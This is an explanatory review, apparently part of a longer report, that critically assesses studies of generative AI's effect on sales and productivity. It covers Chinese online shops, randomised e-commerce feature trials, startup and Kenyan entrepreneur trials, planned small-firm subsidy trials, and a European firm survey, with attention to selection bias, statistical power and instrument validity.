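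China is much larger than Italy, but OpenAI's decision to cut off API access from mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2024 would make a poor repeat of the Italian experiment. Jiang reports in *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* that developers turned to VPNs and third-party providers on the day of the cut-off and planned to move to Chinese models.

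## Online sellers in a matched comparison and in randomised trials

The Italian ban lasted four weeks and came before most firms had built ChatGPT into their work. Online retail can be studied over a longer period, because the platforms that host small shops record every order and, more recently, every use of their AI tools. Estimates from these records vary widely. One study estimated that subscribing to a platform's AI tools raised shops' monthly sales by 51.6%, while trials that gave AI features to randomly chosen shoppers mostly found gains of 2% or 3%.

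### Shops that chose to subscribe

Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its shops already used. The platform began testing the system in March 2024. In April it released tools that write listings and make product pictures and videos. In July it added tools that report on a shop's daily performance, compare it with competitors, suggest products and suppliers, and help with promotions, customer service and deliveries. Each shop got one free month and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

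The platform's records show which shops used the AI, when, and for what, along with their monthly sales from October 2023 to July 2025. These records measure adoption better than most sources do, and they cover the small shops that job advertisements and patents miss.

For shops with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), Barwick and colleagues estimate that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%. The average order value therefore grew by only a few percent. Adopters also reached more customers, changed their product range faster and offered better quality and service. The smallest shops gained the most in proportion to their sales.

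The estimate comes from matched difference-in-differences. Matching makes the parallel-trends assumption more believable because it compares young, fast-growing shops with each other. But it can't account for owners' plans. Suppose two shops sell phone cases and have identical records until one adopts AI, with sales of 40,000 yuan a month and the same growth. One owner has just signed with a new supplier and subscribes to the AI tools to write 200 listings. The other has taken a full-time job and is letting the shop run down.

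Barwick and colleagues report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm their results. This is potentially the most valuable check in the study, because an instrument can separate the effect of AI from the owner's plans if it is unrelated to those plans. For example, if a platform advertised its AI tools to an arbitrary set of shops, the advertising would be a good instrument. If it advertised to shops that it expected to grow, the instrument would have the same flaw as the matching, and the two estimates would agree because both were wrong. Even a sound instrument measures the gain only for compliers, which here are the shops that adopted AI because of the instrument.

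The pattern of gains offers some further support for a causal effect. Gains were largest among shops whose costs had been highest relative to sales, and in markets where demand is hard to predict and shoppers often fail to find the right product. Cheaper routine work and better information should help most there. If the gains arose only because adopters were keener, there would be no particular reason to expect this pattern.

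Two other findings are less persuasive. Adopters spent less staff time on each order, but a shop that gets 47% more orders with the same staff hours spends 32% less time on each, whatever caused the increase. The smallest shops had large proportional gains, but a shop with ten orders a month can double its sales with one popular product, so those gains could reflect good timing as easily as AI. Barwick and colleagues' model leaves open which shops should gain most, because well-run firms may be better at choosing which AI suggestions to follow, as stronger entrepreneurs seemed to be in a Kenyan trial of an AI adviser.

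### Features tested on random shoppers

Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan, who worked on that study, also worked on seven randomised trials described in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). One of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms ran the trials between September 2023 and June 2024. Six randomised shoppers and one randomised products, while prices and the rest of the service stayed the same. Sellers did not decide who got the AI, so their plans can't explain the results.

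Sales data are available for five of the trials:

| AI feature | What the comparison group got | Size and length | Sales with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers, two months | 16.3% higher |
| Search queries interpreted and rewritten | Basic translation | 1.8 million shoppers, nine days per language | 2.9% higher |
| Extra product descriptions | The existing description, if any | 4.8 million shoppers, one week per language | 2.1% higher |
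| Personalised phone notifications | Standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million shoppers, one day | 1.6% higher, not significant |
| Rewritten titles for Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products, twelve days | 4.5% lower, not significant |

The chatbot's 16.3% sales gain comes mostly from answering questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered. The platform kept its human agents for problems after a sale, so shoppers without the chatbot got no answer, and some may have left in annoyance. In a separate comparison with human agents, the chatbot raised sales by 3.7%, with a confidence interval from about −6% to +14%. When the chatbot could pass difficult questions to a person, sales were 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, a marginally significant result. Fang and colleagues call 11.5% a conservative lower bound on the gain in this kind of service.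 That seems generous, because the chatbot alone did not clearly outperform human agents.

The benefit of AI-written product descriptions also depended on the existing text. Nearly half of the products the platform sells directly had little or no text, because their Chinese suppliers put the information in pictures. Among English-language listings, AI text raised sales by 6.5% for products with descriptions of fewer than 50 words and had no significant effect on the rest.

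The search trial covered Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the platform's older translation system had handled poorly, so gains may be smaller in languages it handled better. Shoppers whose queries the AI rewrote looked at slightly fewer products before they bought one.

Only about 40% of shoppers in the AI group for notifications received AI-written messages. If chance decided which of them did, the gain for those who received one would be about 4%, but still not distinguishable from zero. The estimate is imprecise even with 13.7 million shoppers because only 0.16% of them bought anything that day. The AI's advert titles did worse than the originals, perhaps because the model had not been trained for advertising. In one example, the model dropped the words "New Arrival" from the front of a title for sunglasses, where shoppers would have seen them first.

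The other two trials did not measure sales. The platform's own analysts reported that an AI agent raised the success rate in disputes over reversed card payments by 15%, and that live translation raised customers' satisfaction with support by 5.2%. They gave no margins of error.

Where sales rose, it was because more shoppers bought something, while spending per buyer barely changed. Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year and found no increase, which makes it less likely that the AI led shoppers to make purchases they regretted. Shoppers who had bought little before gained more than regular customers. Nordqvist (2026), in *An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment*, reports a similar result from a trial on a livestream shopping platform, where access to a chat assistant raised sales by 3% and cut the return rate by 12.55%.

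Fang and colleagues estimate a combined gain of $4.63 to $5.18 a year per shopper from four of the features. This is probably too high for the average customer. About half of it comes from search, where the estimate is based on the three poorly served languages. They also assume that a typical shopper asks the chatbot something every two months, although the trial included only people who had asked a question. They leave out the adverts, where sales fell, and assume that the first weeks' gains last all year. The platform's managers had also picked the features that looked most promising.

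### Accounting for the difference

The combined effects of the features tested in the trials fall well short of the shops' 51.6% growth. The more generous estimates are 2.9% for search, 6.5% for sparse descriptions and 4% for notifications. If one shop gained from all three and the effects multiplied, its sales would rise by 14%. Including the chatbot's 16.3% brings this to 33%, but only if every customer had a question that would otherwise have gone unanswered.

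Some of the remaining gap could be a real effect of AI. The shops had a wider set of tools, including help with choosing products and suppliers, while the trials kept the range of products fixed. A shop that uses AI to list twice as many products could grow far more than one that only improves its existing pages. The shops also had more time, up to fifteen months after the first tools came out, and no trial lasted longer than about two months. Early sales bring reviews, and reviews bring further sales, which a nine-day trial can't capture. Small shops may also have had more to gain than a large platform with its own engineers.

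Selection could produce a gap of the same size. Small online shops often close or fall idle, and an owner about to give up has little reason to pay for a new tool. In a hypothetical sample, 100 adopters and 100 matched non-adopters all start with sales of 100 a month. Over the next year, a quarter of the non-adopters stop trading, but none of the adopters do. The non-adopters' average falls to 75, so adopters seem to sell 33% more even if AI has no effect. If AI also raises adopters' sales by 14%, they average 114 and the apparent gain is 52%.

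These figures are invented, and Barwick and colleagues' instrument may remove such a bias. Checking trends before adoption would not detect it, because the owners lose interest only afterwards. The shape of growth after adoption would not show whether AI caused the gain either. At the American support centre, chats became shorter in the same week an agent got the assistant, which is hard to explain by anything other than the assistant. But if adopters' and non-adopters' sales diverge slowly over a year, the adopters may be learning to use AI, or their competitors may be gradually giving up.

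The price of the tools is another reason for doubt. If a shop selling 50,000 yuan a month raised its sales by 51.6%, it would sell 25,800 yuan more each month. If it kept a tenth of that as profit, it would earn about 2,600 yuan for a fee of 99 yuan. Owners who expected this would subscribe. Some of those who don't may not have heard of the tools or may lack time to use them, but others may have judged correctly that AI would do little for their shop. In that case, 51.6% could be right for adopters but far too high for everyone else, a pattern known as selection on gains.

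The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, understating what AI did for adopters, because shops that never used the platform's own tools may have used other AI tools. The World of Chinese reports that Chinese online sellers of all sizes took up the free DeepSeek chatbot in early 2025, including a sock seller in Yiwu who used it to write promotional scripts in 36 languages.

Selection probably explains a good part of the 51.6%, because the decision to subscribe is closely tied to an owner's plans. The trials can't show how much, because they tested different tools on a different platform and measured what shoppers spent rather than what shops sold.

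### Sales taken from other shops

If AI improves one shop's kettle listing, that shop may win an order from a shopper who needs only one kettle and would otherwise have bought it from another shop. The adopter's sales then rise without increasing total sales.

Taking sales from rivals can even inflate the estimated gain for the adopter. Suppose a market has two shops, each selling 100. One adopts AI, takes 15 from the other and attracts 5 from people who would not otherwise have bought. It now sells 120 and its rival sells 85. The adopter's true gain is 20%, and the market has grown by 2.5%. But difference-in-differences assumes that the adopter would also have fallen to 85 without AI, so it gives a gain of 35, or 41%. With one adopter among a hundred shops, each rival would lose so little that the estimate would be almost exactly 20%, though most of that gain would still have come from other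 shops.

Barwick and colleagues looked for growth in whole markets. AI should help more where shoppers and sellers lack good information, so they compared product categories that had this problem with categories where information was already good. In the poorly informed categories, sales by existing firms rose more, and more new firms and products entered. An order that moves between two shops in the same category does not change the category's total sales, so Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded markets and did not merely move sales to adopters.

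This is good evidence that not all of the gain came from rivals, but a large part of it still could have. It also depends on the assumptions that the two kinds of category would otherwise have grown alike, and that shoppers didn't pay for extra purchases in one by spending less in the other or on another platform. The size of the growth would be more informative than its direction. If adopters made a fifth of a category's sales and gained 51.6% without taking sales from other shops, the category should have grown by about 10% more than it otherwise would. Extra growth of only 2% would mean that most of the adopters' gain came from other shops or wasn't due to AI.

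Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, made a similar comparison on a Chinese platform where customers commission artwork. The leak of an image-generating model made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than other genres. Zhang and colleagues report that, relative to other genres, average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because 2.21 times as many orders at 0.36 times the price would cut revenue by a fifth. They fit almost exactly as changes in logarithms, since −0.64 plus 1.21 is 0.57. If the figures are log changes, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

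The growth came mainly from cheap personal orders, which suggests that lower prices brought in people who would not have commissioned a picture before. Some customers may also have switched to anime from other genres, and the comparison would count each of them twice, as a gain for anime and a loss for the other genre.

Trials that split shoppers mostly avoid this problem. If AI only moves a shopper's order from one seller to another, the shopper spends the same amount and the trial shows no gain. But shoppers might still buy less elsewhere on the platform. Among other checks, Fang and colleagues tested whether shoppers who saw the new descriptions bought fewer products outside the trial, and found no significant change. They did not publish the figures, which are commercially sensitive. They also couldn't see purchases on other platforms, or tell whether shoppers were buying now what they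 would have bought a month later.

The advert trial split products, so it could have the same problem as a comparison of shops. Adverts with AI titles may have competed with adverts with the original titles for the same shoppers, and each sale that moved from an AI title to an original one would have widened the measured loss.

Platforms can also shift sales between shops by choosing which ones to show shoppers. In *调查* ("Investigation"), written for the Chinese business magazine Caijing, Xin (2026) found that shops posting AI content in bulk can temporarily get extra traffic when a platform is promoting its new tools. The cosmetics brand Proya told the magazine that shoppers clicked on its AI-edited videos 2.4 times as often as on those edited by people, but that those who clicked were a third less likely to buy. Moving one shop up the search results pushes another down. If the platform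 in Barwick and colleagues' study favoured AI content in this way, some of the adopters' growth would disappear once every shop used the tools.

### A lottery among shops

The most direct test would be for the platform to give a random half of its small shops a free year of the AI tools, offer the rest the usual price, and compare the two halves' sales. Dividing the difference in sales by the difference in take-up would give the complier effect, which is the average effect on shops that subscribe only because of the free offer. Researchers could then run the matched comparison within the half offered the usual price, since those owners still chose whether to subscribe. A large difference between the two estimates would point to selection, though part of that difference could arise because the free offer draws in shops with less to gain.

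To measure how much business adopters take from rivals, the platform could offer the tools by lottery to 10% of shops in some product categories and 90% in others. If shops without the offer did worse in the 90% categories, some of the adopters' gain came at their expense.

Large randomised trials with online sellers are feasible. Jin and Sun (2020) offered training in online selling to a random selection from more than two million new shops on a large platform. Shops with access to the training earned more. Jin and Sun also used records of what individual shoppers searched for and viewed to check whether shoppers bought more overall or only bought from different shops, and they report that shoppers were more likely to buy overall. The training did not involve AI, but the same design would work for a subscription to AI tools.

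Where a lottery is impossible, a sudden price change could help. If a platform made its AI tools free overnight, owners who had wanted them but found them too expensive could adopt them without any new plan to expand. That would weaken the link between adoption and expansion plans that makes the 51.6% hard to interpret.

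## Trials that assign AI to whole firms at random

The online shop owners in Barwick and colleagues' study chose whether to pay for AI tools, so their plans may explain part of their growth. Choosing by lottery which firms get help with AI removes this problem. It also lets researchers measure whether faster work leads to higher sales, which trials with individual workers or tasks can't do. A lottery can still overstate the gain if the winning firms take customers from the losing ones, as adopters among the online shops may have done.

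### How many firms a trial needs

Trials of whole firms are rare mainly because sales vary so much between firms. Suppose a lottery gives AI to half of N firms, and σ is the standard deviation of sales, a measure of how widely they vary. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average sales is then 2σ/√N. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with the usual 5% significance test, researchers need an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives

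N = (5.6 × c / g)²

Here c is σ divided by average sales, and g is the gain as a share of average sales.

| True gain in sales | Firms needed if σ equals average sales | Firms needed if σ is three times average sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,500 | 113,000 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 28,000 |
| 20% | 780 | 7,100 |
| 90% | 40 | 350 |

A trial needs four times as many firms to detect a gain half as large. It also needs four times as many if only half of the firms offered a tool use it, because the offer then has half the average effect.

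Controlling for firms' past sales reduces the number of firms a trial needs. If past and later sales have a correlation of 0.9, the number needed to detect a 10% gain falls by 81%, from about 3,100 to 600. This helps less in trials with startups, which have little sales history. Researchers who work with a platform can reach very large numbers of firms, as Jin and Sun did with their training for online shops, but most have to recruit firms one at a time and survey them.

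Recruitment also limits what a trial can show. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but both consist of volunteers. Firms that sign up for an AI programme may gain more than other firms because they are keen, or less because they have already found the easy uses.

### Startups shown where to use AI

The largest gain in these trials comes from an online accelerator, a short programme of training and mentoring for startups, at the business school INSEAD. Kim, Kim and Koning ran a trial there with 515 startups from around the world (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026) to study what they call the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where in a firm AI creates value.

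All the startups had access to AI. Buteau reports in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work* that each received about $25,000 in credits and software from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, along with a weekly three-hour technical class. The groups differed in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control startups studied ordinary entrepreneurship, such as how to define their customers. The other 255 studied how particular companies had reorganised their work around AI. For example, a single product manager at Gamma could release new features without an engineering team, and FazeShift had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

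| Outcome | Startups that studied the AI cases, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (2.7 extra) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Won paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Kim and colleagues' abstract has no confidence intervals, and the interval for the 90% revenue gain is probably wide. If the standard deviation of revenue across firms was three times the average, a simple comparison of 515 firms would give a 95% interval of about 40% to 140%. If it was five times the average, the interval would be 4% to 176%.

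A few successful startups may account for most of the revenue gain, because it was largest at the 90th percentile and above. The top tenth of 255 startups is only about 25 companies. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. If the control group had averaged $2,000, a hypothetical figure, a dozen such companies would be enough to produce the whole difference between the groups.

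Chance could also have put more of the future successes in one group. Suppose ten of the startups were going to take off whatever they were taught. There is a 17% chance that at least seven would land in the treated group, and a seven-to-three split would give that group more than twice the control group's revenue from such firms. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by holding separate lotteries among startups with similar locations, progress and AI use, but nobody can predict which young companies will take off.

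Researchers often limit the influence of a few extreme firms by capping the highest values. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, planned to do this at the 90th and 95th percentiles when checking that the groups were alike. Capping final revenue would reduce the risk that a few lucky firms drive the result, but it would also remove much of the effect if AI helps a few startups become very successful.

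An AI-assisted blog post, Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, cites a chart from the paper showing that 48.1% of the control group and 46.6% of the treated group had revenue. If the chart shows the end of the programme, the workshops did not increase the share of startups with revenue, and the whole gain came from higher revenue among the startups that had any. That is hard to reconcile with the 11-point rise in the share that won paying customers, unless the two measures use different definitions or periods.

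The gain at the top comes from comparing the best performers in each group at the end. These startups may have been ordinary at the start, so the result does not mean that the startups that began strongest gained most. According to Thinking Aides, the gains did not differ by how far a startup had got before the programme or by whether its founders had technical backgrounds.

#### What the founders reported

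Most of the data come from founders' weekly reports. Two people independently checked each use of AI that a founder listed, and a third settled disagreements. This would catch duplicates and invalid entries, but not uses that a founder forgot to list. Founders who spent an hour a week discussing AI may simply have been better at noticing and naming what they did with it.

The fall in demand for investment should be interpreted with even more caution, because the trial measured how much founders expected to raise, not how much they spent. One of the case studies given to the treated group described a company that had used AI to put off raising venture capital. Some founders may have lowered their target because the workshop presented this as good practice, before AI had saved them any money. The labour measure also records hiring plans, so the trial does not show directly that revenue per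 worker rose.

The trial's registration listed revenue and investment plans as secondary outcomes. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. When Kim and colleagues registered the trial, on the day it began, 585 startups had enrolled, 70 more than they analysed. Buteau reports that only 1.6% dropped out, so that figure must be based on a later count. If the 70 left after random assignment, and struggling startups were more likely to leave one group than the other, the comparison would no longer be entirely random.

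#### What the gain measures

At least half of these startups already reported three or more uses of AI before the trial began, so a survey then would have counted most of them as adopters. The trial therefore estimates the gain from learning about more uses, not how much the startups had already gained from adopting AI or how much a firm without AI would gain by starting.

Using the lottery as an instrument, Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This is almost the same result in another form, because 2.7 extra uses at 26% each multiply revenue by about 1.9. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of AI uses, but founders may also have copied a company's pricing or its way of testing products. The control group's workshops on entrepreneurship reduce this problem but don't remove it. AI uses also differ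 from one another, since finding another task for a chatbot is not the same as rebuilding how a company bills its customers.

If treated founders passed the cases on to control founders in the same programme, the estimates would be too low. Thinking Aides describes thorough steps to prevent this.

Ten weeks is also a short time to observe a company. *Learning to Quit?* reports on a trial of intensive business training, unrelated to AI, with 553 American startups. Trained startups were more likely to close and closed sooner, but the survivors raised more money and had higher revenue than the control group's survivors. Part of the difference between the two groups of survivors could arise because training led the weakest founders to give up, which would raise the survivors' average even if no company improved. The survival measure registered for the INSEAD trial would help detect such an effect,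 but the paper came out in March 2026, before six months had passed.

The results seem strong enough to show that young companies with the same AI tools can use them very differently, and that an hour a week of examples leads them to try a wider range of uses. The evidence that the examples nearly double revenue is weaker. Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against treating the figures as a forecast for established businesses. A manufacturer with 500 staff can't change how the whole company works in a weekend, as a founder with three colleagues can.

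### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

A trial with small businesses in Kenya tested access to AI itself. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. These entrepreneurs used it through WhatsApp, and the researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4, to act as a Kenyan business adviser, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

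The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit, but this does not mean the effect was zero. Without using earlier sales data, a trial of 640 firms can reliably detect only an average gain of at least about 0.22 standard deviations, or 22% if the standard deviation equals average sales.

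The assistant's effect also varied with how well a business was doing before the trial. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two effects differed by over 0.20 standard deviations. Both estimates are less precise than the overall average because each uses only part of the sample, and the gain among strong businesses is the less certain of the two.

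Recovery from a bad spell should not explain this difference, because weak businesses without the assistant should have recovered as often as those with it. The possibility of such recovery did cast doubt on some of the customer support results by skill.

Total sales could have risen even though the average effect was close to zero. Suppose the weaker half of the businesses sell 100 a month each and the stronger half 300. If the weaker businesses' sales fall 10% to 90 and the stronger ones' rise 15% to 345, the average percentage change is only 2.5%, but total sales rise by almost 9%. The tool would look useful if the goal were only to raise output, but harmful if it were to help poor entrepreneurs.

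Otis and colleagues looked for the reason in the entrepreneurs' conversations with the AI. Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The researchers conclude that results depended on whether an entrepreneur could tell good advice from bad. This would also explain why weaker workers gained most in customer support while weaker businesses in Kenya lost. A support agent gets a suggested reply to one customer's question, and a poor suggestion does little harm. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales may get ten ideas, some of which would lose money.

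This explanation is plausible, but the trial randomised access to the adviser, not which advice people followed. A struggling owner may cut prices to pay the rent, knowing it is a bad idea in the long run. Better judgement would not help that owner much, because the problem is a lack of cash. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some owners help in choosing among the suggestions and others a small loan.

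The estimate applies to entrepreneurs who were willing to join a study and take advice by text message. It measures the effect of having access to the assistant, so it includes people who hardly used it. The revenue and profit figures come from surveys, and small traders often work them out from memory. Errors that are equally common in both groups make the estimate less precise without biasing it, but the estimate could be biased if the assistant taught people to keep better accounts.

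### Subsidies and training for small firms

Governments that want more small firms to use AI usually pay for training or software, and researchers have registered several trials of this kind of help. The registry entries describe the trials' designs but not their results.

Pereira-Lopez (2025), in *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, describes a Czech programme of group workshops on tools such as ChatGPT. Of the 307 firms that expressed interest, 195 completed the first survey and 168 entered the lottery, which assigned 112 to receive workshop invitations and 56 to receive no programme. Any result will describe firms that were interested in AI and organised enough to fill in a questionnaire, little more than half of those that first came forward.

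*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a planned trial in Chile that would offer a short online course to half of about 900 business owners and ask about revenue and profit two and six months later. The researchers expected that many owners might not take the course. If a quarter took it, their average gain would have to be about four times the smallest gain the trial could detect for the whole group for the effect to be detected. The course teaches marketing, stock control and record-keeping through examples that use AI, and the control group gets nothing until the trial ends. A rise in profit could therefore come from better record-keeping with no help from AI.

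A British trial better isolates the effect of the subsidy. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, planned half-day workshops for 300 to 400 small firms in December 2025, followed by a lottery. About 200 firms would get only the workshop, 50 would also get a paid AI tool free for a year, and another 50 would get the tool and nine months of free consulting. Comparing the first two groups would give the effect of a free tool, and comparing the last two would give the effect of the consulting. But firms in the first group can buy the same tool, and many may do so after the workshop. The trial would then measure the gain only among compliers, the firms that use the tool only if it is free, and there may be few of them.

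Aristidou plans to combine the firms' own answers with official company records, which would help detect over-optimistic sales figures from founders. The trial's original target was 500 firms, and the available resources determined the size of the two subsidised groups.

None of these registry entries, including the one for the INSEAD startups, lists the smallest effect the trial could detect. The formula above, adjusted for unequal group sizes, gives a rough estimate. The figures assume that σ equals average sales.

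| Trial | Firms compared | Smallest average gain it could reliably detect | The same, if past sales have a correlation of 0.9 with later sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEAD startups | 255 and 260 | 25% | 11% |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | 320 and 320 | 22% | 10% |
| British firms, free tool against workshop only | 50 and 200 | 44% | 19% |
| Czech firms | 112 and 56 | 46% | 20% |
| Chilean business owners | 450 and 450 | 19% | 8% |

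The British and Czech trials could show whether subsidies and training increase the use of AI, because those effects may be large, but they would probably fail to detect a 5% or 10% gain in sales. A statistically significant gain in sales from either trial would probably be an overestimate, because only unusually high estimates are significant in a small trial. Researchers could pool the trials to get a more precise average if the trials measured sales in the same way, but a Chilean course and a British software subsidy are different treatments, so the average would not describe the effect of either one.

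## A survey of European firms with American firms as the benchmark

Surveys reach many more firms than trials can, but the firms that answer them have already decided whether to use AI. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this selection problem, using a survey of about 12,000 firms a year in the European Union and 800 in the United States. They replaced each European firm's answer about AI with the answers of five similar American firms, and concluded that AI raises labour productivity by 4%. News sites including heise online (*Economically significant*) and Slashdot (*Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*) repeated the figure.

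The estimate is 2.8% when it is based on the European firms' own answers. The American firms' answers add less than they are meant to, because the choice of American firms depends on how innovative and well managed the European firm is.

### What the survey counts as AI

The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, runs the survey. The six researchers work there or at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Interviewers speak to senior managers or finance directors at firms outside the financial sector with at least five employees. Since 2019 they have asked how far the business uses "big data analytics and artificial intelligence". Firms can answer that they don't use it, that parts of the business do, or that the whole business is organised around it. Aldasoro and colleagues count the last two answers as adoption.

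The survey's definition of AI covers machine learning and neural networks, but also "algorithms" and robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine clerical steps. A wholesaler that analyses its sales records to plan deliveries could reasonably say it uses AI. In Aldasoro and colleagues' data, 24% of small firms and 45% of large ones used it. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, cite a much lower figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, of 13.5% for EU firms with at least ten employees in 2024. Aldasoro and colleagues' shares give more weight to firms with higher value added, which explains part of the difference.

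The data run from 2019 to 2024, and ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, so the 4% mostly reflects older software and is weak evidence about chatbots or coding agents. Castellacci also points out that a firm may use many AI applications at once, some bought and some built in-house, each with its own purpose. A single answer averages over all of them.

Aldasoro and colleagues pool the six years and compare firms with each other. They don't follow the same firm before and after it adopts AI, so they can't use difference-in-differences.

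### What the controls remove

Adopters in the survey had sales per employee roughly a fifth higher than non-adopters, and they differed in many other ways. About 71% of adopters had a formal system for monitoring performance against targets, compared with 46% of non-adopters. About 49% had recently introduced a new product, process or service, compared with 37%. The typical adopter also had more than three times the assets of the typical non-adopter.

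To allow for such differences, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate

y_it = β·AI_it + γ·X_i,t−1 + size + age + (country × sector × year) + ε_it

y_it is the logarithm of sales per employee at firm i in year t, and β is the gain attributed to AI. X_i,t−1 holds four controls from the year before: investment, profitability, debt and total assets. The size and age terms are constants for four size groups and four age groups. The last set of constants means that the regression compares firms only with others in the same country, sector and year.

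| Whose AI use counts | Four controls included | Estimated gain | Standard error (points) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The European firm's own | No | 16.2% | 1.1 | 53,730 |
| The European firm's own | Yes | 2.8% | 1.1 | 35,648 |
| Five similar American firms' | No | 15.6% | 3.0 | 44,844 |
| Five similar American firms' | Yes | 4.1% | 1.9 | 30,228 |

(The gains are differences in logarithms, which the paper reads as percentages. For the larger ones this is slightly too low, and 16.2% should be 17.6%.)

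The controls reduce the gap in sales per employee between European adopters and non-adopters from 16.2% to 2.8%, and total assets probably account for most of the fall. In these regressions, a firm with twice the assets of another has about 31% higher sales per employee. If adopters had about 40% more assets than other firms in the same size group, sector and country, that difference alone would account for the fall. Part of the fall could also come from the change in the sample, which shrinks by a third because many firms lack the financial records that the controls need.

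The 2.8% estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the controls omit innovation and management, so their benefits can be mistaken for gains from AI. It could be too low because controlling for total assets may remove part of AI's effect. Total assets include inventories and unpaid customer bills, which grow with sales, as well as any equipment a firm bought because of AI. Using the previous year's assets helps only if the firm adopted AI recently, and the survey also counts firms that have used it for a decade as adopters.

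### Five American lookalikes

Aldasoro and colleagues then needed an instrument, a variable that affects productivity only through adoption. They took the idea from Rajan and Zingales, who in 1998 ranked American industries by their dependence on outside finance and applied the ranking to the same industries in other countries. The ranking can't reflect conditions in Portugal, for example, because American industries don't respond to them.

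Aldasoro and colleagues apply this idea to single firms. For each European firm, they take the American firms in the same sector and size class. They then compare four traits:

- investment per employee
- whether the firm has issued bonds or shares
- whether it has introduced something new
- whether it has a formal system for monitoring performance

A statistical model reduces the four traits to one number, a propensity score, and the researchers match each European firm to the five American firms with the closest scores. The European firm counts as an adopter if at least three of the five use AI and as a non-adopter otherwise, regardless of its own survey answer.

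American firms invested more per employee than European ones, but matching removes 90% of that difference and balances the other traits about as well. The main results hold with three or seven matches per European response instead of five. But the American sample is small. Only about 3,000 American responses have complete data on the four traits, and they are matched to nearly 45,000 European ones, so each is used about 75 times on average.

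Aldasoro and colleagues argue that American firms work under different laws, policies and economic conditions, so their use of AI should be unrelated to anything specific to Europe. But a European firm's own traits determine which American firms serve as its benchmark, and this is a concern even if American firms don't respond to European conditions.

For example, two Belgian food manufacturers with 100 employees each might be surveyed in the same year. One tracks its performance closely and has just launched a new product, and the other has done neither. The first would be matched to well-run, innovative American firms, most of which use AI, and the second to American firms that mostly don't. The regression would then attribute any difference in the two Belgian firms' productivity to AI, even if neither had ever used it.

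An industry-wide benchmark, like that of Rajan and Zingales, avoids this problem because no single firm can change it. But here the regression already compares firms within the same country, sector and year, which removes anything a whole sector shares. Most of the remaining variation comes from the European firm's own traits and from chance in which American firms answered the survey.

### Could the traits explain the 4%?

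The controls include investment and debt in some form, but not innovation or monitoring. If either of those raises productivity other than through AI adoption, the instrument is invalid. Aldasoro and colleagues chose the traits partly because earlier research links innovation, finance and management to both AI adoption and productivity. Those links make the traits good predictors of adoption but a poor basis for an instrument.

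The direct effect wouldn't have to be large. If firms with a monitoring system were 10% more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, and firms with AI-using lookalikes were 40 percentage points more likely to have such a system, the regression would show a gain of 4% even if AI did nothing. These numbers are invented but not far-fetched. In Coyle and colleagues' British survey, firms with better management scores had higher turnover and more AI.

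The paper's results on innovation suggest that the traits used to choose the lookalikes matter. Aldasoro and colleagues test whether AI makes firms more likely to introduce something new to the firm. Adopters are 3.5 points more likely to do so when AI use is measured by the European firms' own answers, and 7.8 points more likely when it is measured by their American lookalikes' answers. But having introduced something new is one of the four matching traits. European innovators are matched with American innovators, and American innovators use more AI, so at least part of the 7.8 points comes from how the lookalikes were chosen.

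The size of the estimates raises a second problem. Researchers normally divide an instrument's effect on productivity by its effect on adoption, as Cui and colleagues did with the Copilot invitations. Aldasoro and colleagues instead put the American answers directly into the regression, and they don't report how much more often European firms used AI when their American lookalikes did.

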